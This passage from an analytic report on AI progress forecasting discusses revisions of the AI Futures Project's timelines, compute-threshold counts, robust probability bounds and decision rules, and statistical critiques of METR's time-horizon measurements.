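titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on such a model and should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied that decisions such as whether to go to law school depend on some guess about AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Both could be right. A model can be the best guide available and still be too uncertain for a costly, irreversible choice.

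### Dates and methods in 2026

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the first revision of the year, moving Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (Both starting dates are a few months earlier than the ones they gave in December.) METR's revised task set showed faster growth, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold from a 3-year horizon to 1 year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

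In the simplified calculation above, with d at 0.92, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings the date forward by a year, and his lower threshold brings it forward by another two or three months. Most of the shift therefore came from data. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had already given a rough cross-check. It put actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which pointed to 2028.

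By August the group had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed so much about d that their dates were far apart. The group instead gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

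An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, so the threshold matters much less than it did with time horizons.

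However, nobody knows the current uplift very accurately. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 reported an average of 4, but people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, a current uplift of 1.2 gives a wait of 33 months, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months.

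The group also forecast from revenue. The leading AI developer's annual revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the group extended that relationship and guessed how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Each author then chose weights for the three methods.

Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the parameters for all three himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Overall, their dates moved slightly earlier. They also said they were forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible, which their earlier forecasts had left unclear.

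Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that in November METR attributed most of the near-doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress to AI, although Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

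On 10 November, all the authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo's median had been the end of 2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028.

To update the model, they kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moved the median later because it excluded many of the fastest runs. Simpler extrapolations that left out further speed-ups from automation gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

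Keeping only the simulation runs that match an observation applies Bayes' rule, with the original simulations as the prior. But when the prior gives the observation less than a 4% chance, the result depends on a small set of extreme parameter values. Filtering also cannot correct a wrong equation. A search for errors in the model that might explain the unexpected observation reached no firm conclusion.

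Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agreed with the direction of the revision but thought much of it should have come months earlier, since AI companies had already described the speed-up.

### Counting models above a compute threshold

Forecasters also use causal models for quantities that regulators care about. The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of calculations). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028. Its median is 165, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148.

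Kumar and Manning started with the total computing power used for AI each year and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training the models that companies release. They divided that share among models of different sizes using patterns from 2017 to 2023, then counted the models above each threshold. They ran this 1,000 times with different parameter values, including a value between 5% and 50% for the largest model's share of all training compute. They acknowledged that they often had only six data points to set such ranges.

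Kumar and Manning estimated the growth rate of total computing power by subjectively weighting two figures. Historical data showed growth of 6.3 times a year, and a separate forecast based on chip supply gave 3.4 times. They weighted the forecast three times as heavily, which produced a median of 4.1. From 2024 to 2028, computing power would grow about 1,600-fold at 6.3 times a year and 130-fold at 3.4.

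Kumar and Manning barely covered this disagreement in their simulations. They varied the growth rate with a standard deviation of 0.5, which puts the historical rate of 6.3 more than four standard deviations above the median. The 90% range therefore reflects almost none of the uncertainty about the three-to-one weighting. They published results for other weightings in an appendix.

As a check, they ran the model for 2020 to 2023 and found that all 24 actual counts fell inside its 90% ranges. They called this considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it looks because they had set the parameters using data that included those years. In four of the 24 cases, both the forecast and the actual count were zero. They also changed how they sampled the largest model's share for the years after 2024, because they expected more companies to train very large models.

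### What the ranges mean

A 90% range from a simulation is only as reliable as the model's equations and the distributions chosen for its parameters. Running more simulations reduces the random error in the range but adds no information about AI.

Most of the parameters are not estimated from data. For those, the range is a prior carried through equations, so it describes what the authors believe. METR's data constrain the current doubling time, which is why the authors revised it in April. There are no data on the horizon an Automated Coder needs, because nobody has observed one yet. The authors had a survey on how research taste varies among people, but it had 12 responses, and they told readers to treat it with great caution.

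In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same equations and METR data, but their median dates for an Automated Coder were two years apart, which gives a rough idea of how much the results depend on judgement.

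## Bounds that do not rely on a single probability distribution

The data did not determine which of Moss's four trend shapes to use, or the parameter values that put Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates two years apart. The robust approach is to keep every option the evidence allows and report the lowest and highest answers they give. A forecaster could instead take a weighted average of the options, but choosing the weights requires another judgement.

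*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes a set of probability distributions, each complete enough to use alone, such as rival extrapolation models. The forecaster then needs to find the highest and lowest answers the set gives, and statisticians, economists and mathematicians have developed several methods for this.

### What more data cannot settle

Some uncertainty remains however large the sample gets. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes this as an identification problem. A quantity is partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow its possible values but leave more than one.

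Missing data are the simplest case. If an evaluator observes only some outcomes, then

observed successes / all tasks ≤ true success rate ≤ (observed successes + missing outcomes) / all tasks

Suppose an AI attempts 100 tasks, 20 of them turn out to be broken, and it passes 48 of the other 80. Its success rate on working versions of all 100 tasks is between 48% and 68%. The range would be just as wide with 1,000 tasks if 200 were broken. Assuming that the broken tasks are as hard as the rest gives a single estimate of 60%, but long and complicated tasks may break more often.

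Under Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility, stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust. Manski illustrates this with three doctors whose patients' survival rates lie in the ranges 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all patients have the same chance of survival, the rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. Forecasters could combine bounds on the growth rates of several capability measures in this way, but only if they assume that every measure grows at the same rate.

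Partial identification finds all the values consistent with the data and the assumptions the analyst is willing to defend, without treating any of those values as more likely than another. Manski applies the idea to climate science, where several dozen groups run models that nobody can reliably rank. Researchers usually average the projections, partly because the average tends to be more accurate than the typical model. Manski points out that for squared errors this follows from algebra, whatever the quality of the models. He and his co-authors proposed keeping all the credible models and choosing policies with the recognition that any of these models might be right.

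### A set of priors instead of one

The statistician James Berger defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs (*An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*). He held that an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and statistical model would give roughly the same one, in a passage that Lavine (1987) quotes in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*.

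A common way to build the set is to start from one prior and allow for the possibility that it is partly wrong. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the range of posterior probabilities that results. Every prior in the set has the form

(1 − ε)·π₀ + ε·φ

where π₀ is the starting prior, ε is the share of it that could be wrong and φ can be any other prior in a chosen class. The analyst holds the likelihood fixed and lets φ vary.

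The Bayesian example with two years of data shows the effect. The data gave growth of 4 doublings a year with a standard error of 1.13, and the middle prior had a mean of 1.7 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Under that prior, there is a 57% chance that growth exceeds 3 doublings a year, a doubling time under four months. If φ can be any distribution, the extreme cases put all of φ on a single growth rate, the one that best fits the data on one side of 3. The bounds are

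highest = (A·P + ε·M₁) / (A + ε·M₁)

lowest = A·P / (A + ε·M₂)

Here P is the original 57%, and A is (1 − ε) × 0.100, where 0.100 is the probability density of the data under the starting prior. The highest likelihood is M₁ = 0.353 for growth above 3 and M₂ = 0.239 for growth below 3. The chance that growth is above 3 lies between 45% and 69% when ε is 10%, and between 17% and 91% when ε is 50%.

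Allowing every possible prior usually gives a range of 0% to 100%, so analysts have to exclude some priors to learn anything (Pericchi, 1998, *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*). Pericchi also writes that doubt about the statistical model typically matters more than doubt about the prior. For AI trends, a set of priors does not settle whether scores follow a fixed line or a random walk, and that choice alone nearly tripled the standard error of growth in the earlier example.

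Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, argue that robustness and learning partly conflict when the analyst widens the set to include many statistical models. If every model in the set has to give the observed data a similar probability, the answer is stable but the data cannot change it much. Relaxing that requirement gives the data more influence, but the posterior can then vary widely between models.

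### Uncertain growth and uncertain volatility

Finance researchers have built similar sets for random walks. In 2002, Zengjing Chen and Larry Epstein modelled investors who do not trust any single estimate of the average return. They held volatility fixed and let the average return, which plays the role of the growth rate, vary over time within a band. Merton had shown that the average return is harder to estimate than volatility.

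The set of priors must also be consistent over time, because a planner who can use one prior today and an unrelated one tomorrow may make choices tomorrow that contradict today's plan. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) credits Chen and Epstein with rectangularity, the condition that prevents this. A rectangular set contains every combination of admissible beliefs about successive periods. For example, a set that allows AI growth of 0.33 or 1.67 doublings a quarter must also allow 0.33 in one quarter and 1.67 in the next.

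In 1995, Marco Avellaneda, Arnon Levy and Antonio Parás found bounds on the prices of options, which are contracts whose value depends on a future price. They let volatility vary within a band but kept the average return fixed, as the theory of option pricing does. Shige Peng later extended this idea into a general theory of probability, which includes a version of the bell curve whose variance can lie anywhere in a band.

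The volatility that gives AI the best chance of reaching a target depends on the forecaster's question. Larger random swings raise that chance if AI is behind the pace needed and lower it if AI is ahead.

### The chance of six doublings in a year

Eight quarters of invented data earlier gave separate 95% ranges of 0.33 to 1.67 doublings a quarter for growth and 0.53 to 1.63 for volatility. Suppose a forecaster wants to know the chance that capability will be at least 6 doublings higher after a year. If growth is g, volatility is σ and the shocks follow a bell curve, then the year's progress has a mean of 4g and a standard deviation of 2σ. The chance is

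Φ((4g − 6) / (2σ))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

| Growth, doublings a quarter | Volatility 0.53 | Volatility 0.8 | Volatility 1.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | almost 0% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 3% | 11% | 27% |
| 1.67 | 74% | 66% | 58% |

The point estimates, 1 for growth and 0.8 for volatility, give 11%. Using Student's t to allow for error in both estimates gives 17%. The bounds run from almost 0% to 74%, and neither 11% nor 17% alone shows how much the answer depends on growth.

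When growth is slow, higher volatility raises the chance of reaching 6 doublings from almost 0% to 8%, because only a run of good luck could produce that many. When growth is fast, the expected gain is 6.7 doublings, so higher volatility lowers the chance from 74% to 58%. At 1.5 doublings a quarter, the expected gain is exactly 6 and the chance is 50% at any volatility.

Letting only growth vary, as Chen and Epstein did, gives a chance between 0.2% and 66% (middle column). These bounds stay the same if growth can change during the year, because faster growth always raises the chance, so the extremes occur when growth stays at one end of its range all year.

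The middle row, where only volatility varies, gives a chance of 3% to 27% if volatility stays constant during the year. If volatility can change during the year, the chance is highest when volatility is high whenever progress is behind the required pace and low whenever it is ahead. Peng's theory gives an exact result for this case, which is the 27% multiplied by 2 × 1.63/(1.63 + 0.53), or about 1.5, making 41%. The lowest chance falls from 3% to 1.5%. If growth is 1.67, letting volatility change raises the upper bound from 74% to 87%. A forecaster who thinks AI progress would not follow this pattern can require volatility to stay constant.

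The ranges for growth and volatility do not form a joint 95% region. Each contains its true value in 95% of repeated samples, but both might do so together in as few as 90%. The box they form also includes pairs of values that the data barely support, because the standard error of the growth estimate is σ/√8, where σ is the volatility. If volatility were only 0.53, a growth rate of 1.67 would be 3.6 standard errors above the estimate, yet the 74% bound relies on that pair.

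The forecaster can build a joint 95% region by taking a 97.5% range for volatility, 0.50 to 1.83, and then a 97.5% range for growth at each volatility within it. Across this region, the chance of 6 doublings ranges from almost 0% to 85%. The upper bound now comes from growth of 2.45 and volatility of 1.83, a pair outside the original box.

More model releases in those two years would help only a little. Even if we had enough of them to know that the volatility was exactly 0.8, the chance of 6 doublings could still be anywhere from 0.4% to 55%.

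### Formal bounds in research on the pace of AI

AI forecasters have made little use of these tools. Most publish confidence intervals, credible intervals or percentiles from simulations, although Epoch AI kept a set of best-performing curves when it tested for acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) is typical. It puts a log-normal distribution over a range of 1.57 to 2.36 a year for growth in time horizons. That makes values near the ends less likely than values in the middle, whereas a robust bound gives no value more weight than another.

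In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines when a regulator can guarantee both that the monthly risk of losing control of AI stays below a ceiling and that no capability milestone arrives more than 12 months late. The regulator does not know how much protection a month of safety research provides, so it must choose a rule that meets both guarantees for every level of research productivity it cannot rule out.

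Gan's scenario uses figures from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Without any safety research, the final model's risk is 57 times the ceiling, so research must halve the risk about 5.8 times. That takes at least 17.2 months at the scenario's central productivity, even if all computing power goes to safety research. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. No rule can guarantee both promises if productivity might be below 17.2/30, or 57%, of the central value. Gan also constructs a rule that works down to 69%. Under this rule, the company spends its first months entirely on safety research, then repeats the full-speed development path with a smaller share of its growing computing power. It is not known whether any rule works between 57% and 69%.

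This is a formal worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't bound the growth rate of AI capabilities. Gan treats that growth as known, assuming that computing power doubles every six months, and checks a slower 36-month path separately.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove another worst-case result in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company learns about a technology's dangers by scaling it up and by waiting, and it may care less about harm than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly what it wants. A cap on how far the company can scale up in each period, revised as the regulator learns more, gives the best worst-case outcome. If the company chooses to go slower than the cap, society is at least as well off as if the regulator had controlled the pace directly. The worst case is taken over the ways the company might learn and the preferences it might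 have, not over a range of growth rates.

Much other work uses scenarios. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements to restrain AI development, includes a high case with a 75% chance of catastrophe and a low case with 25%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising for one date. Scenarios are useful for planning, but they show results only at the chosen points, whereas a formal bound covers every combination in the stated set. In the worked example, a "slow and steady" scenario and a "fast and volatile" one would give almost 0% and 58%, and miss the 74%.

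### Acting on a wide range

A range of 0% to 74% may seem useless to someone who has to make a decision. In 1954, William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed calculating the largest error that missing survey answers could cause, but Cochran later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Manski replies that when defensible assumptions leave a wide range, researchers should accept a weaker conclusion than they would like, because reporting a narrower one would only hide the assumption needed to produce it.

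A more serious objection is that choosing the set requires judgement. Manski agrees that the set is subjective, though he says it should be credible and draw on data as far as possible. He also acknowledges that decision theory leaves out possibilities nobody has thought of. The set in the worked example excludes growth that speeds up during the year, and the 95% level is a convention. A set can also exclude possibilities that forecasters have considered. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to a research speed-up as large as the one his group inferred in November, so a set that left out anything below 5% would have excluded it. A bound is guaranteed only for the models in the set, but readers can easily assume it is guaranteed to hold in the world.

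A wide range of probabilities can still settle a decision. Suppose planners can buy a safeguard that prevents a loss if capability rises by at least 2 doublings within two years. Over the original box of growth rates and volatilities, the chance of that rise ranges from 56% to almost 100%. A safeguard that costs less than half of the loss is worth buying at every point in that range, so the planners don't need to agree on a growth rate.

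Some advice on AI safety uses the same reasoning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a broad range of timelines is plausible, so developers need a safety approach they could put in place if powerful AI arrived soon. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuing to invest in innovation whatever the timeline, and preparing contingency plans with clear triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks on its own.

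When the best choice changes within the range, planners need a rule for choosing. Suppose a safeguard costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100 if capability rises by 6 doublings in a year. At the point estimate of 11%, the expected loss is 11, so the safeguard isn't worth its cost. With a range of 0% to 74%, there are two common rules:

- Maximin chooses the action with the best worst case. Without the safeguard, the expected loss could be as high as 74, so planners buy it at any price below 74.
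- Minimax regret chooses the action that could fall least far short of the best one. Buying the safeguard wastes 20 if the chance is zero, while not buying it costs 54 more than necessary if the chance is 74%, so planners buy it.

At a price of 50, maximin still favours buying the safeguard, but minimax regret favours going without it, because the largest regret is 50 from buying and 24 from not buying. Manski prefers minimax regret and shows that it often recommends a partial purchase when one is possible. If cost and benefit were proportional to the share bought, planners following this rule would buy about 73% of the safeguard at a price of 20 and 32% at a price of 50.

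## How far the individual measurements can be trusted

All five approaches start from the same scores, so errors in the scores carry over into every forecast. These errors can be large. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. Eleven days later, METR corrected a mistake in its software, and the estimate fell to 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

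Even the corrected score was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee thinks the score did a lot to create the impression that AI progress was speeding up, but he warns that the speed-up may be a statistical artifact. The corrected interval is 3.7 doublings wide, which is about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

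### Too few hard tasks

Opus 4.6's interval is wide because few of METR's tasks are too hard for it. None of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set takes a person longer than 30 hours.

METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February that its new task set was already nearly saturated. A month later it tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). METR said it could still recognize a much more capable model, but that scores in this range were too unstable to extrapolate from. Longer tasks are expensive to add because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

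Scores also vary when the tasks stay the same. METR ran five models on its original tasks with both its old and its new testing software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9 minutes to 6, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164.

### The shape of the success curve

The main problem Barry found in his March 2026 analysis for METR was with very short tasks. METR's logistic curve predicts that strong models will almost never fail them, but they occasionally do. A failure where the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success counts ten times as heavily against the fit as a failure at 50%. The fitting procedure therefore flattens the whole curve to assign these failures a higher probability. The flatter curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length and reaches 50% at a longer one, and there are no tasks beyond 30 hours to lower its far end.

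Barry demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

He then fitted about ten other curves. Some allowed a small chance of failure on every task, and others averaged the results of tasks of similar length without assuming a formula. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most models varied less. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. The curve with one slope for all models put Opus 4.6 at about 8 hours and 20 minutes.

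The penalty on steep slopes, a mistake that METR corrected in March, had a similar effect. It raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and tended to lower those of the weakest, so growth looked a little faster than it was.

### Public tasks

The descriptions and solutions of about 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Barry recalculated the horizons without those tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

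Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five long AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of its attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. The tasks also involve optimization, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Barry therefore thinks the scores are probably legitimate and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can influence a horizon.

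### Noise in the human times

METR's task lengths are uncertain too. Barry estimated the error by comparing different people's times on the same task, and METR's guesses with the times it later measured. In natural logs, the error has a standard deviation of 0.78 for one person's time and 1.05 for a guess. If n people finish a task, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.78/√n.

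Because of these errors, the listed times for the longest tasks are mostly too high. The set contains more short tasks than long ones, so a task listed at 20 hours is more likely to be a shorter task that took people unusually long than a longer one that they finished quickly. This inflates the measured horizons of strong models that solve the longest tasks. When Barry counted every task above 8 hours as exactly 8 hours, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10% to 15%.

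He also used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the data, but an analyst can add more, see what happens and work backwards:

1. Multiply each task's length by a random factor. The variance of the added noise, in logs, is λ times the variance of the noise already in the data.
2. Do this 200 times for each value of λ and refit the horizon each time.
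3. Fit a curve to the results: horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(bλ).
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the original noise. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon × e^(−b).

For Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the uncorrected one. This implies that b is about 0.45, so doubling the noise raised the horizon by 57% on average. The correction had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

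SIMEX's weakness is that it extends a trend into a region with no data. Even in the simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. The correction did bring different methods closer together, which is somewhat reassuring. Four types of curve gave 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes on the full set, and 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes on the private tasks alone.

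All of these figures lie within METR's published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Barry still considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. But most of his corrections lower the estimate, which suggests that 12 hours was too high.

### A statistical test of the METR plot

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether a different statistical model could predict AI success better than METR's. They compared two new models with the single-slope curve, which had already beaten METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures. All three use the same basic equation:

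log-odds of success = α − β·f(log of human time)

Here α is the AI's ability and β is a slope shared by all AIs. The single-slope curve assumes that f is a straight line. Model 1 lets f bend but never fall. Model 2 also gives each task its own difficulty, and allows for similar tasks to be hard or easy together and for an AI's repeated attempts at a task to have similar results.

They split METR's 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They graded the predictions with proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster most for reporting the true probabilities. Two of the rules graded the predicted probabilities as a whole, and two graded the 50% and 80% horizons directly. They weighted the tasks in three ways, and both new models did better than the single-slope curve on all 12 resulting measures.

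Most of the improvement came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of their new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the three models gave nearly the same results, so the new method does little to settle the dispute over Opus 4.6. The differences for individual AIs were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and the evidence for the new models comes from pooling the differences across AIs.

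Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability α without converting it into human time. After rescaling, it matched METR's horizons for frontier AIs almost exactly (R² = 0.996). They did not dispute the exponential growth. The bend in f between 2 and 30 minutes was too local to change the overall trend. However, they warned that on tasks longer than METR's current ones, difficulty could rise much faster or slower with human time, and that a straight-line model would not reveal this.

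### Who set the times and which tasks counted

Some critics think the data are too weak for any statistical method to correct. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that the best models of 2025 had horizons between 1 and 4 hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. If a model's true success rate on such tasks is 50%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. On a curve with β = 1, a score of 63% instead of 50% would raise the estimated horizon by a factor of 1.7. The essay adds that many of these tasks are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises. Companies train heavily on such skills, so the chart may reflect their priorities more than general progress.

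The essay's author suspected that the exponential trend followed almost automatically from the logistic curve. A METR employee replied by fitting a different curve, which produced noisier horizons but still an exponential trend. Another reader estimated success rates separately around each task length and found wider intervals but a similar trend. These replies address the concern about the curve but don't help much with the 14 tasks, since every curve is fitted to the same ones. Other commenters disagreed about whether that matters. One said that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data, and another replied that people need to know the recent trend.

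Witkin (2026), in *Against the METR graph*, focuses on the people who set the human times. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and its original paper used 286 successful attempts at 97 of the longer tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that nobody can generalize from so few people to all software engineers. He also objects that METR paid participants by the hour, at $50 to $100, so slower work earned more.

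METR also paid for speed. The fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to the average time on the task multiplied by the full hourly rate. Someone on course for this bonus who worked for twice the average time instead of the average would lose as much in bonus as they gained in hourly pay. Someone with no hope of being fastest had less reason to hurry. METR says its human times are probably too long because its testers, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers, lacked the background knowledge that people have in their own jobs. In a separate note, METR acknowledges that top engineers would be faster and that reasonable changes in how it handles human times could shift horizons by more than a factor of 1.25.

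Witkin also estimates that almost two-thirds of the task families he could identify carried some risk that models had seen the tasks or their solutions. METR's check of public tasks suggests that such exposure made little difference for most models, but METR classed far fewer tasks as public than Witkin considered at risk.

Finally, he objects that METR's tasks are too neat. In the 2025 paper, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks. METR has since added some open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Success on tasks that a computer can check is therefore weak evidence of how well models do work that needs judgment.

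### One main source

If several independent groups measured the same models, forecasters could estimate each group's errors. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Fabricio Costa audited the public record up to August 2026 and found that 52 of 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. He calculated that, given how unevenly the results were spread, the record was equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. Many results from one task set are useful, but they share that task set's errors.

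Costa also looked for AI systems with both a METR horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them, and found only 7 among his 62. Companies rarely disclose training compute for closed models, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no estimate. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate, but none had a METR horizon. This is a problem for causal models that link computing power to capability, because they need both measurements for the same systems. Costa chose the 62 systems himself, so these shares describe only his sample.

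Seven systems also had horizons from both METR's original tasks and the revised set of January 2026. Costa fitted a line to the logs of the two:

log of new horizon = constant + 1.206 × log of old horizon

If the revision had changed every horizon by the same factor, the slope would be 1. A slope of 1.206 means that if one model's old horizon was twice another's, its new horizon is 2.3 times the other's. The 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so there is evidence that the scale stretched, but it is weak. Costa estimated that detecting a 10% stretch reliably would take about 31 systems tested on both sets.

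### Which errors change the growth rate

Costa's equation can also describe other errors. Suppose that

ln(measured horizon) = c + (1 + k)·ln(true horizon)

The constant c cancels out when a forecaster calculates growth, but k makes the measured growth rate (1 + k) times the true one. With k at 0.206, a true doubling time of 165 days is measured as 137. The stretch in the scale could therefore account for most of the drop from 165 to 131 days in METR's January revision.

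Slow testers mostly affect c, as does the choice between an ordinary and a geometric average, which METR says would change human times by about 25%. Even very large differences in level can leave the growth rate unchanged. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually, but the trend was similarly exponential.

An error that affects only the strongest models works like a positive k, and it matters most when the record is short. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-5 had one of about 3 hours in August 2025. The table shows the doubling time from each of these models to Opus 4.6 under four estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon, with the other two horizons unchanged.

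| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected figure | 12 hours | 4.7 months | 3.0 months |
| Adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 5.1 months | 4.5 months |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 5.2 months | 4.8 months |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 5.5 months | 7.2 months |

The most pessimistic estimate lengthens the doubling time by less than a fifth when the trend covers almost three years, but more than doubles it when the trend covers six months. A trend through two points is crude, but a fit to a handful of recent models has the same weakness. A single strong score near the limit of the task set is poor evidence that growth has changed.

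METR defends its long-run trend with the same reasoning. Its task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors in human times have little effect on the slope. One of the original paper's main authors wrote that it didn't matter whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3. This is roughly right. With 11 models spaced evenly over six years, changing the first model's horizon from 0.5 seconds to 3 changes the growth rate by about 0.2 doublings a year, compared with METR's estimate of 1.7.

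He also passed on a concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR may have misjudged the acceleration in 2025, because it only guessed the lengths of most of the long tasks. Suppose METR's guesses are accurate for one-hour tasks but twice too long for eight-hour ones. A horizon that appeared to grow from 1 hour to 8 would really have grown from 1 to 4, so two doublings would look like three. METR could also be underestimating the lengths of long tasks, because it ignores failed human attempts, which makes long tasks look shorter than they are if people fail them more often.

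A similar problem arises when forecasters apply the trend to real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), an essay by a commentator, compares data on how OpenAI staff use AI with extrapolations of METR's chart. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could do inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. If the gap keeps widening, METR's growth rate is too high for forecasting real work, even if it is right for METR's tasks. But the data cover only five months, and staff may give AI different tasks as it improves.

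### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

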